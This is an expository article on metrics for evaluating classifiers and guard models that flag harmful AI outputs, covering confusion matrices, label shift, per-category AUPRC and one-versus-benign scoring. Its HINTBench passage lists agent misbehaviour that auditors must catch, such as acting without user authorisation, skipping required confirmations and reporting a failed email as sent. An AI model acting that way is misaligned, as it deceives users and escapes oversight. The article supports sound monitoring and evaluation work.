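# Metrics for classifiers that flag harmful AI outputs when class frequencies shift and new harm categories appear

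## What a harm classifier outputs and how its errors are counted

A harm classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is harmful and, usually, in what way. Companies run these classifiers alongside the language models in chatbots and other AI products. Some check what the user types, others check what the model writes, and a flag can block the text or send it to a human reviewer. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models, called guard models. Each classifier uses a taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories such as hate, violence or self-harm, and text that fits none of them counts as benign.

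Developers and benchmark builders have no agreed metric for how well a guard model flags harmful outputs. They report several, and the same classifier with the same errors can score well on one and poorly on another.

### From text to flag

Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is a typical harm classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues explain in *Llama Guard* (2023) that the model receives a numbered list of categories with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each, then a conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the AI's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line listing the categories that the text violates. The probability that the model assigned to the first word provides a score behind this binary verdict.

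Other systems expose their scores. According to its reference pages, OpenAI's moderation service returns a numeric score for each category (violence, self-harm, self-harm instructions and so on) and a single true-or-false value, "flagged". OpenAI's accompanying guide, *Moderation*, suggests using the results to filter content, send a request for review or intervene with the accounts that submitted the content. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety instead grades severity in each category. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) turned those grades into a decision by blocking anything at Medium severity or above.

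In each case a threshold turns the score into a flag. If a classifier gives a text the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ for its *n* categories, a simple overall score is the largest, *s* = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). The system flags the text when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Inan and colleagues used this maximum to compare services whose category lists did not match. Lowering *t* flags more harmful text but also more harmless text.

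Even a classifier that returns only words has a kind of threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that labels text Safe, Unsafe or Controversial. Controversial text is not explicitly harmful but could become risky or offensive depending on context or audience. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer must decide whether to count it as harmful. In *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 such systems, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran one version of Qwen3Guard in a strict mode that counts Controversial as harmful.

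### Prompts and outputs

Judging what a user asks and judging what a model answers are different tasks. Inan and colleagues point out that users mostly request information and AI systems mostly provide it. One guard model can do both tasks, as Llama Guard does when the wording of its instructions is changed. Guards can judge a model's response after it is finished or token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) while the model is still writing, a distinction made in *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models.

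Classifying prompts and classifying responses can give very different results. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and had another language model judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. The prompt and response labels agreed for only 50.46% of the 41,944 resulting pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the pairs contained a harmful response. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

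Part of that gap is a matter of definition. In two of the four datasets from which the prompts came, "malicious" means that the prompt is an injection, a text that tries to override the system's instructions, which need not be a request for anything harmful. The practical difference is still visible within the team's own labels. Four of the classifiers that they fine-tuned on prompts together with responses had to work, in one test, from the prompt alone, and more than half of the interactions they would have blocked were safe. With the response included, the share fell to roughly 40%. (Classifiers trained only on prompts might have done better; the team did not train any.)

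A classifier's results on prompts are weak evidence of how well it flags harmful outputs. This matters when reading results on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, two widely used test sets that, as Inan and colleagues note, evaluate the classification of user prompts.

### One category or several

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, tests chatbots against a taxonomy of 12 hazards. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, sort them into three groups:

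- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which a deployer may switch off where they don't apply: specialized advice and sexual content.

BELLS-O has 11 categories and divides some harms differently from AILuminate. It gives cyber offences their own category, whereas AILuminate puts hacking under nonviolent crimes. BELLS-O also has a category named harmful manipulation, which is not among AILuminate's 12 hazards, but it has none named defamation, which AILuminate includes. A score for "nonviolent crimes" on one benchmark therefore has no exact counterpart on the other.

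A text can also fit more than one category. A threat against members of a religious group, for example, could be both hate and violence. In a multi-label setting a text may belong to several categories, while in a multiclass setting it belongs to exactly one. The two settings calculate probabilities differently, and *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that handles both. For a single-label question such as safe or unsafe, the model converts its raw scores *z*₁, *z*₂, … into probabilities that sum to 1, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), and picks the label with the highest probability. Raising one label's score therefore lowers the probabilities of the others. For its 14 harm categories, the model converts each raw score separately, *p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ᵢ)), and assigns every category whose probability reaches 0.5. If none does, it assigns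 the most probable one.

Human labels have the same problem. AILuminate's rules require annotators to judge the response, not the prompt. Under these rules, a response may violate several categories, or a different one from its prompt's, but annotators need only decide whether it violates any. Such labels are enough to count missed harms, but not to check whether a classifier picked the right category.

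### An invented classifier

The following example uses an invented classifier and made-up numbers to illustrate the error counts. The classifier assigns each AI output to exactly one of four classes.

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled hate | Labelled violence | Labelled self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hate | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Violence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
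| Self-harm | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

This is a confusion matrix, a table of true classes (rows) against predicted classes (columns). It is row-normalised, so each entry is a share of its row's total. Correct labels lie on the diagonal. In the bottom row, the classifier labels 60% of self-harm texts correctly, 10% as violence and 30% as benign.

Shares alone are not enough to count the errors. That also requires the class mix, which is the share of each class (benign included) among the texts the classifier reads. The two mixes compared here are a balanced test set and a stream of traffic.

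| Class mix | Benign | Hate | Violence | Self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Traffic | 99,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 100,000 |

The prevalence of a class is its share of the outputs being classified. Hate has a prevalence of 25% in the test set and 0.6% in traffic. All harms together make up 75% of the test set and 1% of traffic.

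The standard measures are calculated from these counts, here for the balanced set. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier assigns to that class. For hateful texts, it is 700 of 1,000, or 70%. Recall is higher if a harmful text counts as caught when the classifier flags it under any harm category. The classifier flags 850 hateful, 900 violent and 700 self-harm texts this way, for a recall of 2,450 out of 3,000, or about 82%.

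The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags. For plain flagging, the negatives are the benign texts, and the classifier flags 30 of 1,000 (3%). For a single category, the rate depends on which texts count as negatives. One-versus-rest scoring for hate counts all non-hate texts, including other harms, and the classifier mislabels 160 of 3,000 as hate (5.3%). One-versus-benign scoring counts only the benign texts, and the classifier mislabels 10 of 1,000 (1%). Inan and colleagues used both methods in their evaluation, and they warn that one-versus-benign can give optimistic results because it may remove the hardest negatives.

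Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The classifier labels 860 texts as hate and 700 of them are hateful, so its precision for hate is about 81%. For plain flagging, 2,450 of 2,480 flags are correct, so precision is nearly 99%. Precision is calculated from a column of the matrix, so unlike recall, which uses a single row, it depends on how many texts are in each row.

An operating point is a threshold together with the recall and false-positive rate it produces. The matrix above describes one operating point, and a different threshold would give a different matrix.

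Going from the balanced set to traffic with the same matrix takes an assumption. Statisticians speak of label shift when the class mix changes but the texts within each class stay the same in kind. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia detector that doctors train when 0.1% of patients have the disease and still use during a winter outbreak. Far more patients are ill, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray. Write *y* for the true class, *x* for the text (or the X-ray) and *ŷ* for the predicted class, with *p* for the old distribution and *q* for the new. Under label shift *q*(*y*) differs from *p*(*y*), while *q*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *y*). A fixed classifier's prediction depends on the true class only through the text, and it follows that

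*q*(*ŷ* | *y*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *y*).

The rows of the row-normalised matrix stay the same, so multiplying each row by its new total gives the counts for traffic. Of the 600 hateful outputs, the classifier labels 420 hate, 78 violence, 12 self-harm and 90 benign. (Lipton and colleagues put predictions in the rows of their matrix instead.)

Lipton and colleagues call the assumption strong but reasonable in many practical situations, though it probably doesn't hold exactly for guard models. The BELLS-O input set, for instance, omits borderline content by design, and real users write plenty of it, so the benign row would likely change along with the class mix. The method also requires every class in the new data to have occurred in the old, but a novel category, meaning a kind of harm absent from the taxonomy, has no row.

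### Why the choice of metric is disputed

Benchmark builders choose a class mix that may not match the traffic a deployed classifier sees. The BELLS-O input set holds 100 prompts for each harm category and 300 benign ones, which makes it 79% harmful, and Waibl and colleagues say that they do not evaluate real deployment traffic. Self-harm is much rarer in Inan and colleagues' dataset, with 96 such responses against 6,550 safe ones. The harmful shares in live systems are much lower. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 production inputs, automatic labels marked about 0.08% of the responses that got past the filters as harmful. Privacy rules barred people from reading the content. For user input, *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, puts harmful messages at a few percent of one product's traffic, against 43.7% and 100% in its own two test sets, and warns that rankings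 of systems do not carry over between test sets and traffic. Harm taxonomies are also incomplete. Ghosh and colleagues leave emerging hazards to future versions of AILuminate, and a deployed classifier will meet some of them before any taxonomy lists them. A benchmark metric therefore summarises errors on a different class mix from the one in deployment, with some harms missing, and people disagree about which of these problems a published number should guard against.

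Results are commonly reported in three ways. The first is a separate detection score for each harm category. This can be recall at a fixed threshold or a score that covers all thresholds, either AUROC (the probability that a random text from the category scores higher than a random negative) or AUPRC (the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves). The second is a confusion matrix, which shows which categories the classifier mistakes for which. The third is a single average, such as macro recall (the unweighted mean of recall over the classes, also called balanced accuracy) or macro-F1 (the unweighted mean of each class's F1, which is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall).

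## The case for a separate detection score for each harm category

Scoring each category separately turns a taxonomy of eight harms into eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains self-harm content or whether it contains hate. Each question has its own score and threshold, and its results are published separately. Multi-label classifiers already produce output in this form, so evaluators don't have to assign each text to a single class first.

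The developers who argue for separate scores mostly give practical reasons. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a family of guard models from Google, criticizes some existing guards for returning a verdict without a probability or without the type of harm. This limits how far customers can filter for particular harms or set their own thresholds. A tutoring service for children, for example, would want a different limit on violence from a tool for crime novelists. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, also supports giving customers fine-grained control. The classifier scores three severe subcategories separately (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence), because a call to kill the members of a group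 can have different repercussions from an insult to the group.

A text can also fall into more than one harm category. In one batch of production texts that Markov and colleagues selected for labelling, about 40% violated at least one category, but the shares of the five main categories add up to 47%, so some texts must have violated two or more. Annotators of the ShieldGemma test data marked 141 of 4,500 texts as positive for several harms. A classifier that must pick one class for such a text will miss the other harms, while separate detectors can flag each one. Markov and colleagues gave each of their eight categories its own small output network because, in their tests, this kept the categories from interfering with each other better than one shared output did.

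Overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare categories. Self-harm made up 0.09% of a random sample of OpenAI's production texts, so a classifier that missed all of it would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy. Markov and colleagues had a similar problem when they audited their human annotators, because overall agreement between annotators and auditors could be high simply because nearly all text is harmless. They switched to checking, for each category, 10 texts that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 to which the model gave a probability above 50%. They then used an F1 score for each category, which made it easy to see which ones the annotators had misunderstood.

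### Ranking texts by score

Customers choose different thresholds, so papers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds. The table below shows how, using one-versus-rest scoring on eight texts with invented scores from a self-harm detector. Each row gives the results of setting the threshold at that row's score, so that the detector flags that text and every text above it.

| Score | True class | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
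|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Self-harm | 1/3 | 0/5 | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | Violence | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | Self-harm | 2/3 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | Benign | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/4 |
| 0.40 | Self-harm | 3/3 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.30 | Hate | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/6 |
| 0.20 | Benign | 3/3 | 4/5 | 3/7 |
| 0.10 | Benign | 3/3 | 5/5 | 3/8 |

Plotting recall against the false-positive rate gives the ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic), and AUROC is the area under it. There is an easier way to get the same number. *P* is the set of positives, *N* the set of negatives and *s* the score, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a paper on how safety classifiers fail, defines the area as

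AUROC = (1 / (|*P*| · |*N*|)) · Σ 1[*s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ], summed over every *i* in *P* and *j* in *N*.

AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the detector ranks the positive higher. The three self-harm texts and five negatives here form 15 pairs. The top self-harm text outranks all five negatives, the second outranks four and the third outranks three, so AUROC is 12/15, or 0.80. A random ranking would get about 0.5.

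AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Researchers commonly compute it by averaging the precision at each row where a self-harm text appears, which here gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 ≈ 0.76. Joining the points with straight lines gives about 0.71 for the same ranking, but the difference shrinks as the number of positives grows. A random ranking gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the category's prevalence. Researchers disagree about whether AUPRC or AUROC is the better measure for rare classes.

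A deployer cannot learn from either area what will happen at a particular threshold. *AERIC* (2026), which monitors a language model's internal states as it answers, reports both areas on balanced sets of responses and advises readers to treat them as threshold-free measures of ranking. Another experiment in the paper required a threshold, chosen to catch the most harmful answers within the first 16 tokens while flagging no more than 10% of safe answers. On calibration data from one model, this caught about 90% of the harmful answers, and a stricter 5% limit lowered that to 77%. AERIC has one score for all harms, but the same rule would work for each category separately, with a strict limit on false alarms for one harm and a looser limit for another.

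### Reading a score from a language model

To rank the answers of a guard model that responds in words, an evaluator must first convert each answer to a number. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) describe how they do this in *TWGuard*, for a guard that they adapted to Taiwanese usage. They take the log-probability that the model assigned to its first token and exponentiate it to get a probability *p*. The score is *p* if the token was "unsafe" and 1 − *p* if it was "safe", so a "safe" answer with *p* = 0.98 scores 0.02.

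ShieldGemma takes one harm policy at a time and answers the question of whether the text violates it with "Yes" or "No". Writing LL for the log-likelihood of each word, Zeng and colleagues compute

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*).

Raising *T* or *α* pulls the score towards one half. With *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, the settings used in ShieldGemma's evaluation, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The two methods can give different scores. For example, if a model puts 0.60 on the harmless answer, 0.30 on the harmful one and 0.10 on other words, Chu and colleagues' rule gives 0.40 and ShieldGemma's gives 0.33. A model that has learned to answer with one of two words should put very little probability on other words, so the two scores should be close.

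Some commercial services return grades instead of probabilities. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, converts grades such as Low, Medium and High into numbers to compute AUPRC. This works, but a service with only a few grades has few thresholds to choose from.

A more serious problem is that a separate threshold for each harm is of little use when nearly all of a guard's scores are at zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for text and images, one that outputs only a label and one that reasons in words first. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust a threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

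Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, blame the practice of training guards to predict a single verdict token, which they say makes them overconfident. Their own guard scores a prompt or response by how much likelier its wording is under the label "unsafe" than under "safe":

*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe).

Their guard had an error of 0.0875 on a standard measure of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Such a difference alone would not change AUROC or AUPRC, which depend only on the order of the scores, but it matters to a developer who applies one cut-off, such as 0.5, to every category.

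### Three ways to score a category

Inan and colleagues used the highest of a text's category scores for overall flagging, and one-versus-rest or one-versus-benign scoring for single categories. Under the first method, a harmful text counts as caught even when its highest score is for the wrong category.

The maximum also includes every category's false alarms. In the invented classifier, each of the three harm categories wrongly flags 1% of benign texts, for a total of 3%. Zaratiana and colleagues tested a similar rule on responses, marking a response unsafe whenever their guard predicted any harm category, regardless of its overall safe or unsafe prediction. F1 rose from 88.9 to 91.0 on one benchmark but fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the other three, and the average stayed at 82.7.

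For results by category, Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard one-versus-rest. This was possible because its categories are part of its instructions, and anyone can edit them:

1. Put a single category, say self-harm, in the instructions, so that the model should answer "unsafe" only for that harm.
2. Run the model on every text in the test set and read the score from the first token.
3. Compute AUPRC with the self-harm texts as the only positives.
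4. Repeat for the next category.

To teach the model to ignore harms not listed in its instructions, Inan and colleagues took some training examples, deleted the violated categories from the instructions, and changed the correct answer to "safe".

Nobody can edit the categories of a fixed service this way. Perspective, a Google tool for moderating comments, scores traits such as toxicity, insults and threats, but not self-harm. If its general toxicity score were used to detect self-harm, every violent text with a high score would count as a false alarm, which seems unfair because Google never claimed the tool could tell the two apart. Inan and colleagues saw no straightforward way to match such scores to their own categories, so they evaluated these services one-versus-benign.

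This avoids the unfairness at the price of an easier test. Violent texts are often the ones that a self-harm detector finds hardest to reject, since both kinds may describe injuries or weapons, and these are the hard negatives that the authors warn about losing. In the balanced test set, the invented classifier wrongly labels 10 benign, 20 hateful and 50 violent texts as self-harm:

- One-versus-rest, the false-positive rate is 80/3,000, or 2.7%.
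- One-versus-benign, it is 10/1,000, or 1.0%.

Recall is 60% either way, but precision rises from 88% (600 of 680) to 98% (600 of 610) with no change to the detector. AUROC and AUPRC can change too. Removing the violent text and the hateful text from the ranking of eight texts above raises its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.89 (8/9) and its AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.92.

A detector scores better on one-versus-benign than on one-versus-rest only if the other harms set it off more often than benign texts do. This is because the one-versus-rest false positive rate is an average of the rates on benign texts and on each of the other harms, weighted by how many of each the test contains. The condition is likely to hold for closely related harms such as hate and violence, but much less likely for unrelated ones such as defamation and drug sales.

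### Llama Guard's results by category

In December 2023, Inan and colleagues published the following AUPRC figures for responses. The second column gives the number of responses in the whole dataset. They used a random quarter of these for testing.

| Category | Responses | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 1,909 | 0.835 | 0.725 | 0.558 |
| Sexual content | 347 | 0.787 | 0.258 | 0.161 |
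| Criminal planning | 4,292 | 0.933 | 0.625 | 0.501 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 222 | 0.716 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| Regulated substances | 581 | 0.922 | 0.067 | 0.096 |
| Self-harm | 96 | 0.943 | 0.666 | 0.093 |

The columns don't measure quite the same thing, because Llama Guard's figures are one-versus-rest and the two services' figures are one-versus-benign. This difference probably favours the services, which didn't have to reject texts containing other harms. Leaving out those texts also raises the prevalence of each category, and AUPRC tends to rise with prevalence. The difference in procedure is therefore unlikely to explain Llama Guard's lead. A better explanation is that Llama Guard was trained on the same dataset with the same taxonomy.

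Neither OpenAI's service nor Perspective had a category for drugs or weapons. The lowest scores in the table mostly reflect that gap, so they are weak evidence of how well the services detect anything. When only benign and drug-related texts are counted, about 8% are drug-related, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.08. OpenAI's 0.067 and Perspective's 0.096 are close to that.

Llama Guard's highest AUPRC for responses was 0.943, on self-harm, but its recall there at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.75, narrowly the lowest of the six categories. This fits the argument for setting a separate threshold for each harm, because the model ranked self-harm well and a lower threshold would presumably have caught more of it. The evidence is thin, though, because only about 24 of the 96 responses were harmful, so a single text moves recall by about four percentage points.

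Inan and colleagues also tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation set of 1,680 examples, which they treat as prompts. Zeng and colleagues object that the texts, taken from a web crawl, resemble neither prompts nor model outputs. For overall flagging, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.837 with its own categories. It rose to 0.847 when the instructions listed OpenAI's categories with a short description, and to 0.872 when they also included two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856. A developer could therefore adapt Llama Guard to a new taxonomy without retraining it, although differences this small on 1,680 examples should be interpreted with some caution.

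Llama Guard performed worse on the same set when scored one category at a time than when scored on overall flagging. One-versus-rest scoring penalises a correct "unsafe" label if the model assigns it to the wrong category. Llama Guard puts violence and hate in one category, whereas OpenAI separates violence, hate and hateful threats. Llama Guard also has no specific guidance on harassment or graphic violence.

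The invented classifier shows how large this penalty can be. It gives 450 harmful texts in the balanced set the wrong harm label. For overall flagging, all 450 count as caught, leaving 550 misses and 30 false alarms. Summed over the three one-versus-rest tests, there are 1,000 misses and 480 false alarms, because each of the 450 texts now counts as a miss for its own category and a false alarm for another. Whether this penalty is too harsh depends on what the system does after a flag. The label hardly matters if the system only blocks the text, but it has to be correct if a self-harm flag brings up a crisis line.

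### Reporting by category in other papers

Markov and colleagues also published AUPRC by category, and Inan and colleagues followed them in choosing that metric. On test data labelled with OpenAI's taxonomy, OpenAI's classifier scored from 0.970 for sexual content to 0.606 for graphic violence, with self-harm at 0.807. To compare it with Perspective, Markov and colleagues matched the categories as closely as they could. For sexual content, for example, they used the highest of Perspective's scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation. They marked such figures as inexact and gave Perspective no figure for self-harm. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on its own taxonomy, but Perspective scored higher on most categories of a set of online comments, including threats (0.749 against 0.614). Unlike OpenAI's violence category, the threat category in that set does not cover graphic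 violence. Markov and colleagues take the results as further proof that a classifier's taxonomy needs to match the one used to test it.

Their results on production traffic are a better argument for separate scores. They tested a training method intended to help the classifier apply what it learns from public data to real traffic. In the version trained on the most data, AUPRC rose from 0.443 to 0.533 for graphic violence but fell from 0.843 to 0.818 for hate. The mean over all eight categories rose from 0.713 to 0.728, so someone who saw only the mean would not know that hate detection got worse.

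Zeng and colleagues reported one-versus-rest AUPRC for four harms, on both prompts and responses. ShieldGemma was also trained on obscenity and violence, but their test data held only 40 and 70 examples of these, respectively, and they published no results for them. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image guard, also gives AUPRC for each category. It cautions that its false-positive rate for a category is not the rate on safe images, because the negatives also include harmful images from other categories. The 2.7% and 1.0% in the example above differ for the same reason.

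Several recent guard papers lead with overall results instead:

- *UniGuard* (2026) uses F1 for safe versus unsafe and a measure of calibration as its main metrics.
- Lek and colleagues use F1 and AUPRC for the same two-way decision.
- Chu and colleagues add precision, recall and the false-positive rate, all for flagging harmful prompts of any kind.
- Tasawong and colleagues separate prompts from responses and English from other languages, but sort texts only into safe and harmful.

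Zaratiana and colleagues use macro-F1 for safe versus harmful as their headline figure, even though their guard scores 14 harm categories independently. One reason may be that another language model produced the category labels in their training data, so they describe that part of the training as only weakly supervised. Zeng and colleagues mention a different obstacle, that most guards they wanted to compare with did not predict types of harm.

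### Where the errors go

The main objection to separate scores is that they count a detector's errors without showing which labels the misclassified texts received. As an example, the table shows how the invented classifier labels hateful and self-harm texts in the balanced set before and after a small change to the classifier. Benign and violent texts keep their labels.

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled hate | Labelled violence | Labelled self-harm |
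|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, original | 150 | 700 | 130 | 20 |
| Hate, changed | 50 | 700 | 230 | 20 |
| Self-harm, original | 300 | 0 | 100 | 600 |
| Self-harm, changed | 400 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Every category has the same recall, precision and false-positive rate as before, whether these are calculated one-versus-rest or one-versus-benign. The changed classifier also still flags 2,450 of the 3,000 harmful texts. But it labels 400 self-harm texts as benign, compared with 300 for the original. Anyone worried about self-harm would therefore prefer the original, even though the usual scores are identical.

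The areas under the curves have the same weakness. In the ranking of eight texts, a violent text scored 0.90 and a benign one 0.60. Swapping their scores would leave the one-versus-rest AUROC at 0.80, because both texts count as negatives.

Supporters of separate scores can fix this particular problem by also reporting, for each category, the share of texts flagged under any harm, which is 70% for self-harm in the original and 60% after the change. That share would still not show which harm the detector mistakes for which. An AUROC for each pair of categories would show more of this, but the number of pairs grows quickly as categories are added. Zeng and colleagues had to go beyond detection scores to explain GPT-4's poor results by category, because a low AUPRC for harassment could not have shown which texts were causing it. They explained that GPT-4 had marked 76% of hate speech as harassment,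 though some of those labels may be fair, since their definitions of the two categories overlap.

Separate scores leave a reader with six, eight or fourteen numbers per classifier, and readers who want to rank classifiers will be tempted to average them. For Llama Guard's responses, the average over the six categories is 0.856. That average gives self-harm, with about 24 test texts, the same weight as criminal planning, with more than 1,000. OpenAI's service averages 0.40 over the same categories but scores 0.769 for overall flagging, largely because the average counts a harm the service never offered to detect as if the service detected it badly.

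## The case for reporting which categories are mistaken for which

A developer who publishes the whole confusion matrix leaves the choice of metric to the reader. Each entry *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of texts of true class *i* that the classifier labels as class *j*. When each text has exactly one class, these counts determine every metric that depends on a fixed threshold. Recall comes from the rows and precision from the columns, and F1 and the macro averages follow from those two. The share of harm *i* that passes as benign is the benign entry in row *i* divided by the row's total, and accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of texts. Readers cannot reconstruct the matrix from the metrics, since the original and changed versions of the invented classifier have the same recall and precision but different matrices.

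Readers can also compute figures the developer never thought of. For example, Llama Guard treats violence and hate as one category. A customer with that policy would not mind if the invented classifier labelled a hateful text as violence. The classifier's recall is 70% for each of the two categories, but its recall for the merged category is (700 + 130 + 150 + 700) / 2,000, or 84%, which readers could not calculate from the separate recalls alone.

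The most useful distinction is between harmful texts that the classifier puts in the wrong category and harmful texts that it fails to flag. The table shows what happens to 1,000 texts of each kind in the balanced set.

| True class | Right category | Wrong harm category | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Violence | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 600 | 100 | 300 |

Self-harm is the most worrying category because the classifier labels 30% of self-harm texts as benign. Hate and violence together account for 600 errors, and the largest group of these (280) comes from confusing the two. That confusion matters little if the system blocks every flagged text, but a self-harm text labeled as benign is never flagged, so it reaches the user.

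### Harms that pass unflagged

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small classifiers of prompts that run without a graphics processor. They used distillation, in which a large model labels the training data and smaller models learn to reproduce its labels. The large model was Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the data were about 97,000 prompts in seven harm categories or none. They tested the results on 6,361 other prompts, 5,761 of them harmful, whose labels did not come from Llama Guard.

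Every model's most common error on harmful prompts was to label them safe. Llama Guard 3 blocked 73.6% of the harmful prompts, and a student model with half a billion parameters blocked 70.8%. The models most often missed hate and defamation, followed by illicit acts. The student's errors were mostly failures to flag harmful prompts at all, but its macro-F1 of only 0.503 on the balanced part of the test set could also have come from confusing one harm with another. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude from the error pattern that greater sensitivity would fix most of the remaining errors but cause more false alarms.

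Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, added a similar column to their matrices. They tested whether language models can audit an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools. Each risky step belongs to one of five categories:

- Goal: the user did not authorise the action.
- Capability: the agent's tools or permissions do not support it.
- Factual: the agent asserts something without evidence.
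- Procedural: the agent skips a required check or confirmation.
- State: the agent loses track of what it has done, for example by reporting a failed email as sent.

The auditor reads records that average 24 steps and lists the risky steps in each, with their categories. A listed step matches an annotated step if the two are within three steps of each other. GPT-5.5's results are below, rounded to whole percentages of each row.

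| True category | Goal | Capability | Factual | Procedural | State | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 55 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| Capability | 9 | 26 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 46 |
| Factual | 6 | 3 | 18 | 7 | 5 | 62 |
| Procedural | 16 | 9 | 7 | 17 | 3 | 48 |
| State | 7 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 24 | 43 |

In every row except Goal, GPT-5.5 missed more steps than it labelled correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same overall score (an F1 of 45.9 against 44.4 when the category has to match), but it labelled 47.4% of the State violations correctly. It missed 31.4% of them and called 6.6% Procedural, both lower rates than GPT-5.5's.

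A published matrix also lets readers check the claims made about it. Wang, Hou and colleagues write that both models recognise Goal and State violations best. This is wrong for GPT-5.5, which has a higher figure for Capability than for State.

### Errors that point to the category definitions

When a classifier mistakes each of two categories for the other, the boundary between them may be unclear. In *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,405 harmful Arabic prompts into seven categories. Their classifier labelled 28 harm-to-others prompts as self-harm and 27 self-harm prompts as harm-to-others. It also labelled 12 bullying prompts as harassment and 14 harassment prompts as bullying.

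The classifier confuses self-harm with harm to others, and bullying with harassment, probably for different reasons. Self-harm and harm to others are easy to tell apart by definition, because they differ in who gets hurt. The classifier seems to confuse them because words for weapons and injuries occur in both. Bullying and harassment overlap in meaning, so two careful people might disagree about the same prompt. A confusion matrix shows which categories are mistaken for which, but someone has to read the texts to find out why.

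The direction of the mistakes also matters, and it is easy to misreport. Fetouh and colleagues first say that their classifier labelled 18 harm-to-others prompts as bullying, 18 as fraud and 18 as harassment. They later say that it labelled 18 prompts from each of those categories as harm-to-others. Only the first version fits their recall and precision figures. These imply that about 84 harm-to-others prompts received another label, which is enough for these 54 mistakes and the 28 others reported. But they also imply that only about 75 prompts were wrongly labelled harm-to-others, which is too few for the second version's 54 mistakes and the 27 others reported.

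A taxonomy can also put nearly identical content in two places. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that judges images, users' requests about them, and AI responses. They published a confusion matrix for 3,900 test examples in 15 harm categories, of which 1,600 were responses. The guard chose the right category for 2,990 examples (76.7%), against 73.3% for GPT-5.4. Its most common error was labelling unfair content as toxic content (26 cases), followed by labelling fraud or deceptive action as violation of personal property (25 cases). The second pair overlaps because the taxonomy puts plagiarism under personal property but academic dishonesty, which includes plagiarism at school, under fraud.

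The guard had the most trouble with false beliefs. It classified 60 of 114 correctly but mistook 14 for unfair content and 13 for toxic content. Some of these errors may be due to the labels. Software matched each image to descriptions of 55 subcategories and kept only the best match, even when several fit, so a reasonable answer can count as wrong. However, human reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 checked items from the dataset correct.

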